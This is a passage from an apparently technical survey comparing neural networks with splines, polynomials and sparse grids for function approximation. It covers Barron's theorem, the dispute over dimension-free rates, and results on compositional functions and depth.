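| Navier–Stokes, incompressible (horizontal velocity) | $5.5\times10^{-5}$ | 17,027 | $1.4\times10^{-9}$ | 14,283 |
| Euler, compressible (pressure) | $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | 8,772 | $3.0\times10^{-10}$ | 5,476 |

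The networks stop improving at nearly the same error on all four problems. On Poisson's equation, going from 3,297 to 12,737 parameters reduced the error only from $8.9\times10^{-5}$ to $6.3\times10^{-5}$. The splines improve at about the rate the theory predicts. Roughly halving the knot spacing of the degree-6 spline, which raised its parameter count from 1,369 to 4,761, divided its error by 68, close to the predicted $2^6=64$.

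The splines' high degree matters a great deal here. On the Poisson problem, a spline of degree 2 with 4,225 parameters had an error of $8.2\times10^{-4}$, while a network with only 129 parameters had an error of $3.4\times10^{-4}$. A comparison using only quadratic splines would therefore have favored networks.

Burgers' equation is a simple model of a wave that steepens as it travels. Duvigneau's solution has a steep front that moves across the domain, with little happening elsewhere. A network with 249 parameters reached an average error of $2.9\times10^{-4}$, while a degree-6 spline had an error of $3.7\times10^{-2}$ with 1,369 parameters and $1.2\times10^{-3}$ with 4,761. Only splines of degree 4 and above overtook the networks, and only at about 17,000 parameters.

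Duvigneau attributes the network's advantage to its ability to concentrate units where the solution changes quickly. Evenly spaced knots mostly cover regions where the solution is flat. Packing the knots more closely along one axis would not help much, because the front moves, but some splines allow extra knots in any small region. Duvigneau suggests these splines as an improvement but did not test them, so the Burgers result favours networks over splines with evenly spaced knots, not over splines in general.

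The two methods also differed in where the residual was evaluated and in arithmetic precision. Duvigneau used random points for networks and points matched to the knots for splines, but repeating the Poisson test with spline-like points for the networks made almost no difference. Precision mattered more. The networks ran with 32-bit numbers and the splines with 64-bit ones, and switching the largest four-layer network to 64 bits cut its error from $6.3\times10^{-5}$ to $5.7\times10^{-6}$, which is still 1,500 times the error of the best spline.

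The different treatment of the boundary is a stronger objection to the comparison. For the splines, Duvigneau fixed most boundary values before training the remaining coefficients. For the networks, mismatch at the boundary was an extra term in the quantity to minimise, so training had to balance reducing it against satisfying the equation. On the Poisson problem, the network's error was largest at the boundary, so some of the gap probably comes from this choice and would shrink if the network satisfied the boundary conditions by construction. Duvigneau did not test this or report computing times.

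### Smooth targets and rough ones

All of Duvigneau's solutions are smooth, which suits splines of high degree. Morrow and colleagues varied the smoothness in a plain fitting task with no equation to solve. They trained more than 16,000 models, including ordinary deep networks and a design of their own called the shallow universal polynomial network, or SUPN. It has one hidden layer, and each unit applies the S-shaped function $\tanh$ to a polynomial of the inputs where an ordinary unit would use a weighted sum:

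$$f(x)=\sum_{n} c_n\tanh\bigl(q_n(x)\bigr).$$

Since $\tanh(t)$ is close to $t$ for small $t$, the single unit $S\tanh(q(x)/S)$ comes as close as we like to the polynomial $q$ when $S$ is large enough. A SUPN can therefore match any polynomial this closely with one extra parameter.

On smooth functions of one variable, the plain polynomial was still the most accurate once it had enough coefficients. On the Runge function, its error fell exponentially, while the error of the trained SUPNs fell only as a power of the number of parameters. SUPNs were more accurate than ordinary networks and often reached the same error with a tenth of the parameters.

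The ranking changed when the target had a kink or a jump. For $|x-0.2|^{1/2}$, whose slope is infinite at one point, ordinary networks and SUPNs were about equally good, and both were better than polynomials. Morrow and colleagues saw the same pattern with randomly drawn functions. Polynomials were best when the functions were infinitely smooth and clearly the worst when they had no derivative. On functions with one derivative, polynomials tied with SUPNs, ahead of ordinary networks. So the claim that polynomials beat networks in one dimension holds only for smooth functions. A spline with a knot at the kink would probably do very well on the rough targets, but the comparison did not include splines.

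In two dimensions, ordinary networks gave the lowest error on one smooth-looking target, a pattern of ripples whose value depended only on the distance $r$ from a centre. Polynomials did worse because they were built from products of functions of $x$ and functions of $y$, which fit circles poorly. Morrow and colleagues note that in polar coordinates the problem would become the one-dimensional one on which polynomials had already done best. The network is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't know about the symmetry, since someone who does can change coordinates and keep using polynomials.

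These experiments used exact data. When Morrow and colleagues added 5 per cent noise to the samples of a ten-variable function, every method levelled off at an error of about 5 per cent. High accuracy is worth pursuing when the samples come from an equation or a precise calculation. The labels in image and language tasks are never that exact, so it doesn't matter there that a network fails to reach the tenth digit.

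### What networks can represent and what training reaches

Michaud and colleagues found cases in which good weights certainly exist but training does not reach them.

One example was the function $\cos(2x)$. Trained ReLU networks approximated it less accurately than linear interpolation, which joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. As the first section explained, a shallow ReLU network can produce any such chain of straight pieces. The networks had as many parameters as the interpolation and could have copied it exactly, so the whole shortfall in this case is a failure of optimisation.

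Another case was a formula with six variables, $x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3$. Four hidden units are enough to multiply two numbers. If $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function with $\sigma''(0)\neq0$, then for small $\lambda$

$$xy\approx\frac{\sigma(\lambda(x+y))+\sigma(-\lambda(x+y))-\sigma(\lambda(x-y))-\sigma(-\lambda(x-y))}{4\lambda^2\sigma''(0)}.$$

The first two terms add up to a constant plus $\sigma''(0)\lambda^2(x+y)^2$, the other two do the same with $x-y$, and the difference of the two squares is $4xy$. Twelve units can therefore compute the whole formula as accurately as we like. But the approximation becomes exact only as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the output weights grow in exact proportion to $1/\lambda^2$. Training did not find this solution. The error fell slowly as the networks grew and stayed at least ten orders of magnitude above the rounding limit.

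Better optimisers recover much of the lost accuracy. Michaud and colleagues replaced Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent, with BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients and uses it to choose the next step. After one network had converged, they also trained a second on the remaining error, scaled up to ordinary size, and added the two together. On functions of one variable, this reduced the error to about $10^{-14}$, up to eight orders of magnitude better than well-tuned Adam. On the six-variable formula, the error fell only from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$.

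In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to much harder problems. They looked for solutions of fluid equations whose gradients become infinite after a finite time. The solutions they wanted are unstable, meaning that the slightest disturbance steers the fluid away from them. A simulation that moves forward in small time steps is likely to miss them because its rounding errors are disturbances. The researchers rescaled space and time so that each solution became a fixed shape in one or two variables, then represented that shape with a network built to have the known symmetries and the correct behaviour at infinity.

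They trained it with the Gauss–Newton method, which at each step treats the network as linear in its weights and solves the resulting least-squares problem, much as one would for a polynomial. Together with staged training, this reduced the residual to about $10^{-13}$ for two solutions of a one-dimensional model, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. For the two-dimensional equations, the largest residuals were between $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-7}$.

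However, a small residual does not guarantee an equally small error. In a follow-up paper, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) trained the same network several times on one two-dimensional problem, changing only the initial weights. Every run reached a residual of about $10^{-6}$, but the solutions differed by $10^{-4}$ on average and by $10^{-3}$ where the solution was steepest. Training had focused too heavily on the steep region. When they divided the residual by the local slope of the solution, the runs agreed to about $10^{-8}$. Adding staged training brought the residuals of the two-dimensional solutions down to between $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-13}$.

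The plateau near $10^{-4}$ in Duvigneau's experiments therefore comes from ordinary training, not from networks themselves, but the high-precision results are much weaker evidence that networks are a good choice in low dimensions. The 2025 discovery paper explicitly claims no gain in speed or efficiency and does not offer its method as a general solver. It contrasts the networks mainly with time-stepping simulations, so we don't know whether splines or Chebyshev polynomials would have done as well with the same rescaling and optimiser. Such optimisers also scale poorly. In their full form, BFGS and Gauss–Newton work with an $N\times N$ table of numbers for $N$ weights, which is manageable for a few thousand weights but impractical for a billion.

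The usual advice still holds for routine problems. Makridakis, writing as a numerical analyst, judges that machine learning is in an "unfavourable position" for simple tasks, in terms of computation and reliability, and that its possible advantages lie in high dimensions.

### Between two variables and ten

How many variables count as "a few" depends on the accuracy one needs. In 2022, Michaud and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, using splines for functions of one or two variables and networks for functions of three or more. They based this on formulas from physics textbooks. For formulas with more than two variables, networks often improved faster with size than linear interpolation did.

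Later tests suggest a more gradual change. In *Interpolating amplitudes*, Bresó-Pla, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) approximated functions that give the probabilities of particle collisions and can be very slow to compute. Networks did worse than classical methods on the one function of two variables. On four functions of five variables, networks did better at low and medium accuracy, but polynomials or other classical methods did better at high accuracy, where more data no longer helped the networks. Training again seems to have been the main limit. With a million samples of one function, ten times as many training steps reduced the error from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $1.5\times10^{-5}$.

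Even in the ten-variable test that Morrow and colleagues ran a year later, SUPNs were about ten times more accurate than ordinary networks. With 100,000 samples, the estimates of the polynomial's higher coefficients became unreliable beyond about 1,000 terms, and the researchers needed ten million samples to measure how well the polynomial itself could approximate the target. But the target was a sum of terms that each involve only one or two variables, which makes it much easier to approximate than a typical function of ten variables.

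Splines on a full grid soon become impractical as the dimension grows, because they need too many coefficients. Duvigneau's best Poisson fit used 69 coefficients per axis, or 4,761 in two dimensions. The same resolution takes 328,509 coefficients in three dimensions and $2.4\times10^{18}$ in ten.

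## Barron's theorem and the dispute over dimension-free rates

Unlike a spline with fixed knots, a network can fit its building blocks to the target. The oldest explanation for the success of networks is that this freedom helps on a particular class of functions. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that on this class the error of a shallow network falls at a rate that does not depend on the number of variables, while every method with fixed blocks suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about whether this rate is due to the networks or to the class being easy to approximate.

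### The theorem and its constant

Barron describes a function by the waves that add up to it:

$$f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

Each frequency $\omega$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Its direction is the one along which the wave varies, and its length $|\omega|$ measures how fast the wave oscillates. The Fourier transform $\hat f(\omega)$ gives the wave's size and phase. Barron's constant adds up the sizes, counting each wave in proportion to its frequency:

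$$C_f=\int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

If $C_f$ is finite, then for every $W$ there is a shallow network $f_W$ with $W$ S-shaped units such that

$$\int \bigl(f(x)-f_W(x)\bigr)^2\,d\mu(x)\;\le\;\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{W}.$$

Here $\mu$ is any probability distribution of inputs in a ball of radius $r$ around the origin. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most $2rC_f/\sqrt W$, and halving this bound takes four times as many units, whatever the input dimension.

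For the Gaussian bump $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt d$. With 100 variables and $r=1$, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 with 40,000 units, or about 4 million parameters. Barron also gives an example with infinitely many variables, where the input is a whole signal. In that example $C_f$ is at most 1, so 400 units are enough for the same accuracy on the unit ball.

### Drawing the units at random

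The proof does not construct the network. It draws the units at random and shows that a typical draw is good enough.

First we write $f$ as an average of units. Inside the ball, a wave of frequency $\omega$ varies along a single direction, over a distance of at most $2r$, so its total rise and fall is at most $2r|\omega|$. A staircase of many small steps can follow it as closely as we like, with step heights that add up to no more than $2r|\omega|$. Each step is the limit of S-shaped units as they get steeper. If we weight the staircases by $|\hat f(\omega)|$ and add them, the total step height is at most $A=2rC_f$, which is why $C_f$ contains the factor $|\omega|$. Apart from the constant $f(0)$, $f$ is then an average of functions of the form "plus or minus $A$ times a step", each with its own probability.

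Next we draw $W$ of these functions independently and average them. At any input $x$, each draw has the right expected value and lies between $-A$ and $A$, so its variance is at most $A^2$ and the variance of the average is at most $A^2/W$. Since this holds at every $x$, it also holds on average over the inputs. At least one set of draws must have an error no larger than the average over all sets, so some network has a mean squared error of at most $A^2/W$.

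This is Monte Carlo integration again, with random units in place of random sample points. Barron credits the sampling step to the mathematician Bernard Maurey. We can't do this sampling in practice, because the probabilities depend on the Fourier transform of the unknown target.

The second step requires only that the target be an average of units with bounded total weight. Later researchers therefore often leave out the Fourier transform and define the Barron class directly as the set of weighted averages of network units, usually ReLUs, with bounded total weight.

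### Why fixed blocks fail on the same functions

Consider the waves

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(x_{j_1}+x_{j_2}+\dots+x_{j_{10}})\bigr)$$

on the unit cube in 100 dimensions, where each wave uses ten of the variables. There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to choose the ten. The waves are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the cube.

A method that fixes $N$ blocks in advance can only produce functions in one $N$-dimensional space. Barron proves that no such space comes close to all of $2N$ orthogonal functions. If each function has length 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto the space add up to at most $N$. At least one projection therefore has a squared length of at most 1/2, so that function's squared distance from the space is at least 1/2. In our example, even eight trillion fixed blocks leave a root-mean-square error of at least 0.5 on one of the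 waves, compared with 0.71 for always answering zero.

Barron's upper bound, adapted to the cube, guarantees an error of 0.1 with about 1.6 million units. The guarantee covers every function with the same constant, including a mixture of all $1.7\times10^{13}$ waves. The choice of units has to depend on the target, because no single set of 1.6 million achieves this error for all these functions.

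Higher frequencies supply even more orthogonal waves, but these waves must be lower to keep $C_f$ within its limit. By balancing the two effects, Barron shows that for any choice of $N$ fixed blocks, some function with constant at most $C$ has an error of at least

$$\kappa\,\frac{C}{d}\,N^{-1/d},$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed positive number. With 100 variables, halving this bound takes $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as many blocks. The bound applies to polynomials, to splines with fixed knots, and to kernel methods once the sample points are given.

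Kůrková and Sanguineti (2002), in *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation*, found classes with an even wider gap. For some periodic units, no number of fixed blocks can bring the worst-case error below a certain positive constant, but networks of those units still reach an error of order $W^{-1/2}$. Fixed blocks fail because such a class contains infinitely many orthogonal waves of full height, and a finite set of blocks can't come close to all of them.

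Barron's theorem supports methods that choose their blocks after seeing the target, and networks are one such method. Kůrková and Sanguineti put splines with movable knots and sums of sines with adjustable frequencies in the same category. Lee Jones had already proved the $W^{-1/2}$ rate for such sums of sines, and Barron explains that he studied S-shaped units because people commonly used them, not because they were uniquely suited to the task.

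### What the constant can hide

Kůrková and Sanguineti call the term "dimension-independent" misleading, because fewer functions satisfy a fixed limit on the total weight as the number of variables $d$ grows. The rate stays the same, but the constant in the error bound for a particular family of functions may grow exponentially with $d$.

Products show how this happens. If $f(x)=g(x_1)g(x_2)\cdots g(x_d)$ and the wave sizes of $g$ add up to $a$, then those of $f$ add up to $a^d$. The Gaussian bump is such a product with $a=1$, so its constant stays small. Multiplying it by $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$ and rescaling to height 1 raises $a$ to about 1.32. For 100 variables, the constant then exceeds $10^{12}$, while the Gaussian's is at most 10.

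Barron acknowledges that the constants are often exponentially large. Functions that depend only on the distance from the origin typically have such constants, though the Gaussian is an exception. As a partial remedy, he gives the network the squares of the inputs as additional inputs. The squared distance is then a weighted sum of the inputs, and the constant comes from an integral over one variable instead of $d$.

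Barron also argues that many functions in science and engineering have moderate constants because people build them by adding, multiplying and composing simpler functions. He derives rules for how the constant changes under each operation. This makes it plausible that the class includes many practical functions, but it doesn't measure the constant for any real task. The rule for products also allows the constant to grow exponentially with the number of factors.

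An estimate of the constant can also be too high. The majority function takes $d$ zeros and ones and returns 1 if at least half of them are ones. A bound based on its Fourier coefficients grows faster than any power of $d$, although a single unit with a sharp step computes the function exactly.

When the constant is moderate, the theorem also helps with the number of samples. As Barron showed in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, a suitably chosen network fitted to $n$ noisy samples has a mean squared error of order

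$$C_f\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}.$$

Ignoring constants, reaching a typical error of 0.1 with 100 variables and $C_f=10$ takes about two billion samples. For functions with two bounded derivatives, Stone's rate gave $10^{52}$ samples.

All this assumes that we can find the right units. Barron shows that it is enough to add them one at a time, keeping the earlier ones fixed, but adding each unit still requires a search over a direction and a shift, with many local optima. He knew of no algorithm that provably finds an accurate network for this class in time polynomial in $d$.

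### Is the class simply small?

Barron's exponent of 1/2 is close to the best possible, but not quite. Later researchers improved it by dividing the units into groups of similar ones and sampling each group separately, much as pollsters sample each region of a country. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, settled the question for shallow networks with bounded total weight. On the Barron class for ReLU units, the best possible root-mean-square error falls as

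$$N^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2d}}.$$

The extra term matters when there are only a few variables, but with 100 variables it raises the exponent only from 0.5 to 0.515. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lists a similar theory for deeper networks as a major open problem.

The metric entropy of the class (the number of bits needed to describe its members) gives the same exponent. This is the basis of the main objection to Barron's explanation. In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Mao and Xu compare the Barron class with a Sobolev class, which consists of functions with $r$ derivatives bounded in the mean-square sense. The exponent for that class is $r/d$, and the two exponents agree when

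$$r=\frac d2+\frac32.$$

For 100 variables this is 51.5 derivatives. (The Fourier transform gives a meaning to half a derivative.) Knowing that the target is in the Barron class is therefore as informative as knowing that it has 51.5 derivatives. On a Sobolev class this smooth, polynomials reach the same rate as networks do on the Barron class. So do networks with inner weights fixed at evenly spread values and only the weights in the final sum adjustable. Mao and Xu conclude that dimension-independent rates come from the low complexity of the target class and not from an advantage of the architecture.

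Barron himself made a similar comparison in 1993, noting that traditional methods reach the same rate on functions with about $d/2$ derivatives. Comparing how the error falls with the number of samples $n$ also supports Mao and Xu. For $r=51.5$ and $d=100$, Stone's formula gives a squared error of order $n^{-0.507}$, almost the same power as in Barron's bound. So the good rates depend on a strong assumption about the target.

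But two classes of equal size can contain very different functions. A single unit $\max(0,w\cdot x+b)$ belongs to the Barron class by definition. It has a kink along a hyperplane and fewer than 1.5 derivatives in the mean-square sense, far too few for the Sobolev class with 51.5 derivatives. Barron's original Fourier condition is stricter. It excludes functions with such a kink, since every function with a finite $C_f$ has a continuous first derivative, but on any bounded region it admits the square of such a unit, whose second derivative jumps.

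The difference matters a great deal to a method with fixed blocks. Siegel and Xu prove that on the Barron class for ReLU units, the best choice of $N$ fixed blocks has a worst-case error of order

$$N^{-\frac{3}{2d}}.$$

The exponent for 100 variables is 0.015, compared with 0.515 on the Sobolev class of the same size. Fixed blocks lose nearly all their speed when we switch to a class that takes the same number of bits to describe, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Jinchao Xu is an author of both papers, and the earlier one describes linear methods (those with fixed blocks) as "dramatically worse" than shallow networks on this class.

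Mao and Xu are right that the theorem gives no reason to expect networks to do better on functions with 51.5 derivatives. But on the Barron class, shallow networks come close to the limit set by metric entropy and fixed blocks do not. The modern definition partly favours networks in this comparison, because it builds the class from network units. Shallow networks still do better than fixed blocks even under Barron's Fourier condition, which makes no reference to networks. No approximation theorem can establish how often practical targets satisfy either condition.

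### Sparse grids

With sparse grids, by contrast, the smaller class is the full explanation. Sparse grids start from tent functions of different widths. In one variable, level 1 is a single wide tent, level 2 adds two tents half as wide, level 3 adds four narrower ones, and so on, with each level correcting the approximation from the levels before. In $d$ variables, the building blocks are products of tents, one per variable, each with its own level $l_j$.

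Suppose that the mixed derivative of $f$, taken twice in every variable, never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. The coefficient of a block is then at most

$$M\,2^{-d}\,4^{-(l_1+l_2+\dots+l_d)}.$$

A block that is narrow in many directions contributes very little, so we can leave it out. In $d$ variables, a full grid of level 5 includes every block whose levels are all at most 5, while the sparse grid includes only those whose levels add up to at most $d+4$. For ten variables, this reduces the number of grid points from $8.2\times10^{14}$ to 13,441.

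Neural networks can approximate this construction. Blanchard and Bennouna (2020), in *The Representation Power of Neural Networks*, studied functions with bounded mixed second derivatives that are zero on the boundary of the cube. They showed that shallow and deep networks reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ adjustable parameters, up to a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ whose exponent grows with $d$. They also proved that no method whose parameters depend continuously on the target function can do better, except possibly in the logarithmic factor.

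Sparse grids reach the same power of $\varepsilon$ with blocks fixed in advance, so the entire gain comes from assuming a smaller class, as Mao and Xu would say. But this class also excludes ReLU units with slanted boundaries, such as $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$, whose mixed derivatives are not bounded along its diagonal kink.

The following table compares the classes for 100 variables. It lists the exponent $a$ in each method's error rate, $N^{-a}$ up to logarithmic factors. A larger $a$ means the error falls faster as $N$ grows.

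| Function class | Fixed blocks | Shallow networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bounded derivatives | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 51.5 derivatives, bounded in the mean square | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Bounded mixed second derivatives | 2 | 2 |
| Barron class for ReLU units | 0.015 | 0.515 |

The logarithmic factors are largest for mixed derivatives, even though their value of 2 looks best by far. Barron judged that these factors made such methods impractical from about ten variables upward.

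### Approximation power among networks

Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, go further and argue that approximation power is a baseline that nearly all neural architectures share. Their theorems cover feedforward networks in general, including transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The main requirement is at least one operation that is not affine, so it must do more than take weighted sums and add constants. Technical conditions also apply, and one excludes units that oscillate forever, like the cosines in the three-parameter formula. Every qualifying architecture is universal, achieves the standard optimal rates on the usual smoothness classes, and can imitate many classical algorithms. Kratsios and colleagues therefore advise comparing architectures by their inductive bias, symmetry, stability, scalability and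 behaviour in training.

This claim is only about how neural architectures compare with one another. Networks can still approximate better than splines or polynomials, and they do on the Barron class. On an ordinary smoothness class, the optimal rate suffers from the curse of dimensionality, so sharing it is a modest achievement in high dimensions. Architectures with equal rates can also have very different constants, so one may need far more parameters than another for the same task.

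The same paper gives a reason to look beyond smoothness. The square root function and a typical path of Brownian motion (the jittery path of a particle pushed about by random collisions) have essentially the same smoothness on the interval from 0 to 1, so a theory based on smoothness gives the same estimate for both, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ units. But a short calculation produces the square root, and Kratsios and colleagues show that about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ units are enough for it. They write the calculation as a sequence of elementary operations and replace each one with a small piece of network.

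With many variables the difference can be enormous. Consider the function that takes the lengths of all direct roads between $k$ towns and returns the shortest distance between every pair. For 20 towns it has 190 inputs. If we treat it as an arbitrary function with bounded slope, the network's size grows like $\varepsilon^{-ck^2}$, where $c$ is a positive constant. A standard algorithm computes it in about $k^3$ steps, or 8,000 for 20 towns. Each step adds two distances and keeps the smaller of two candidates, which a ReLU network can do exactly because $\min(a,b)=a-\max(0,a-b)$. For networks with other kinds of units, Kratsios and colleagues obtain a size that grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a fixed number of towns. The function looks difficult if judged by its derivatives, since it has kinks wherever two routes tie for shortest, but it is easy to compute because each step involves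 only a few numbers.

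## The view that target functions are compositions of small functions

Tomaso Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and others think that most functions worth learning, like the shortest-path function, break down into steps that each involve only a few numbers. In their view, deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality because their layers can follow the same steps.

In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function of $d$ variables compositionally sparse if one can compute it in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with $d$, each with at most a small, fixed number of inputs. Those inputs can be original variables or the results of earlier steps. Strictly, the definition applies to a family of functions, one for each $d$, because polynomial growth has no meaning for a single value of $d$.

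### A tree with eight inputs

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, explain the idea with a function of eight variables:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8)=h_3\Bigl(h_{21}\bigl(h_{11}(x_1,x_2),h_{12}(x_3,x_4)\bigr),\;h_{22}\bigl(h_{13}(x_5,x_6),h_{14}(x_7,x_8)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The function is structured like a knockout tournament with eight players. Four small functions each take a pair of neighbouring inputs, two more each combine a pair of those results, and a seventh combines the last two. The whole function has eight inputs, but each small function has only two.

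Suppose each small function has $r$ bounded derivatives. A shallow network can approximate such a function of two variables to within $\delta$ with about $\delta^{-2/r}$ parameters. We build one network for each of the seven functions and connect the networks as the functions are connected in the tree.

We then need to know how the errors add up. Let $h$ be a function that takes the outputs of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let $P$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the approximations of the three. Then

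$$h(h_1,h_2)-P(P_1,P_2)=\bigl[h(h_1,h_2)-h(P_1,P_2)\bigr]+\bigl[h(P_1,P_2)-P(P_1,P_2)\bigr].$$

The second bracket is at most $\delta$, because $P$ is close to $h$ everywhere. The first compares $h$ at two nearby points. If $h$ is Lipschitz, meaning that moving both inputs by at most $t$ moves the output by at most $Kt$, this bracket is at most $K\delta$. The error is therefore at most $(1+K)\delta$ after two levels and $(1+K+K^2)\delta$ after three. For $L$ levels and $K\ge1$, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives the simpler bound $LK^{L-1}\delta$.

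The deep network needs about $7\varepsilon^{-2/r}$ parameters, the sum of the parameters needed for the seven small functions. A shallow network that relies only on the smoothness of $f$ needs about $\varepsilon^{-8/r}$. For $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the deep network needs 700 parameters and the shallow one $10^8$. If $K=1$, each small function has to be accurate to within $1/30$ to keep the total error below 0.1, which raises the deep network's parameter count from 700 to 6,300. With 1,024 inputs, the deep network needs about 100,000 parameters, or ten million if we account for the accumulated error, and the shallow one needs about $10^{1024}$.

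The saving depends heavily on $K$. A tree with a million inputs has only 20 levels, so $K=2$ magnifies the errors by a factor of about a million. In a chain of 1,000 steps, the factor would be about $10^{301}$.

Poggio and colleagues extend the argument to any arrangement of steps without loops. If step $v$ has $d_v$ inputs and $r_v$ bounded derivatives, the number of units is of order

$$\sum_v \varepsilon^{-d_v/r_v}.$$

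A step can therefore need few parameters because it has few inputs or because it is very smooth. The function $|x^2-y^2|$ is a smooth polynomial followed by an absolute value. The absolute value has a kink but only one input, so about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ parameters are enough to approximate the whole function to error $\varepsilon$. Approximating it as an arbitrary Lipschitz function of two variables takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$. For an error of 0.001, the first approach takes about a thousand parameters and the second about a million.

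### What depth adds

The figure of $10^8$ applies to approximating every function of eight variables with a bounded slope, and tree functions are only a small part of that class. Some tree functions are easy for a shallow network. For example, the sum $x_1+\dots+x_8$ fits the tree, and Poggio and colleagues note that deep networks have no advantage for addition. Proving that depth matters requires finding particular functions that a small deep network can approximate but a shallow network can approximate only if it is much larger.

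Matus Telgarsky found an example with a single input, the sawtooth from the first section. On the unit interval, the tent that we feed into itself is

$$T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max\bigl(0,x-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

The outer tent traces one complete tent while the inner tent rises from 0 to 1 and another while it falls, so the number of teeth doubles. After $k$ repetitions, a network with $k$ layers of two units each produces $2^k$ straight pieces. A shallow network has at most one more piece than it has units. For $k=20$, the deep network therefore has 40 units, while a shallow one needs more than a million.

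Allowing some error doesn't help the shallow network much. The sawtooth crosses the height $\tfrac12$ about $2^k$ times, but a chain of $p$ straight pieces can cross it at most $p$ times. If $p$ is much smaller than $2^k$, the approximation stays on one side of $\tfrac12$ for long stretches, and over about half the interval the sawtooth is on the other side. The average error is then at least about $1/8$, compared with $1/4$ for the constant function $\tfrac12$. Telgarsky proved similar gaps between deep networks and networks with fewer, but still several, layers.

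Other examples have many inputs. Four smooth units can multiply two numbers, as shown earlier, so a tree of 99 multiplications computes the product of 100 numbers with 396 units. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2016 that a single hidden layer needs $2^{100}$ units, or about $10^{30}$, to do this to arbitrary accuracy. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir constructed functions of the distance from the origin that a network with two hidden layers can approximate with a moderate number of units, but a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many.

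These theorems show that some functions require depth, but not how common such functions are in practice. The sawtooth with 20 repetitions has a slope of about a million, and few practical targets resemble it.

### How many samples composition saves

Composition also reduces the number of samples. Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler proved this for networks with smooth units, and Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved it for ReLU networks. Schmidt-Hieber writes the target as a chain of stages, $f=g_q\circ\dots\circ g_0$. Every component of stage $i$ depends on at most $t_i$ variables and has smoothness $r_i$. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected squared error of a well-fitted network then falls as

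$$\max_i\; n^{-2r_i^*/(2r_i^*+t_i)},\qquad r_i^*=r_i\prod_{\ell>i}\min(r_\ell,1).$$

This is Stone's rate for the hardest component, with the number of inputs $t_i$ in place of $d$. The product accounts for how later stages affect the effective smoothness of earlier ones. A later stage with at least one bounded derivative does not reduce it. A square root, whose slope is infinite at zero, counts as half a derivative and halves the effective smoothness of every stage before it.

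If every component has two inputs and two bounded derivatives, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a typical error of 0.1 then takes 1,000 samples, however many variables there are. Without this structure, Stone's rate gave $10^{52}$ samples for 100 variables. The constants depend on how many components there are and how they fit together, so a real problem would need more than 1,000 samples. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that, under mild conditions, no method can improve on the exponent.

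Wavelet estimators, which add up small localised waves from a list fixed in advance, do much worse. Schmidt-Hieber analysed them on targets of the form $h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$, where $h$ is an unknown function of one variable. If $h$ is Lipschitz and there are ten variables, the network rate implies 1,000 samples for an error of 0.1, while the best possible rate for wavelets implies $10^{12}$. Wavelet estimators cannot use the fact that the target depends only on the sum of the variables.

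However, the guarantee in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires nearly all of the network's weights to be zero. With a million samples and the rate $n^{-2/3}$, only about 1,400 weights can be nonzero, ignoring constants, and the fitting procedure has to select them.

Later work has relaxed this condition. The number of weights in a fully connected network grows with the square of its width, so filling in all the connections of a wide, sparse network makes it far too large. In *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, Tang (2025) rearranges the construction to reduce the width to about its square root. The fully connected version then has few enough weights to reach Stone's rate on ordinary smoothness classes, up to a logarithmic factor. Tang applies the same construction to compositional functions.

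Both results still assume that training brings the error on the training data close to its minimum. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the training error exceeds the lowest value any allowed network could reach. Schmidt-Hieber shows that if $\Delta$ is larger than the rate above, the error on new data is of the same order as $\Delta$. Gradient descent therefore benefits from composition only if it comes close to the global minimum, and nobody has proved that it does so in general.

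Modern networks also tend to have far more weights than training samples, which makes bounds based on counting weights useless. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, instead limit the size of the weights and allow the network to be any width. They take the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, with a small correction for the shifts, and require the product over all layers to stay below a limit. A higher limit allows a closer approximation, but the error from having only $n$ samples grows in proportion to the limit.

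For a binary tree whose steps each have two bounded derivatives, their bound on the squared error falls as

$$n^{-1/(4\log_2 d+2)}.$$

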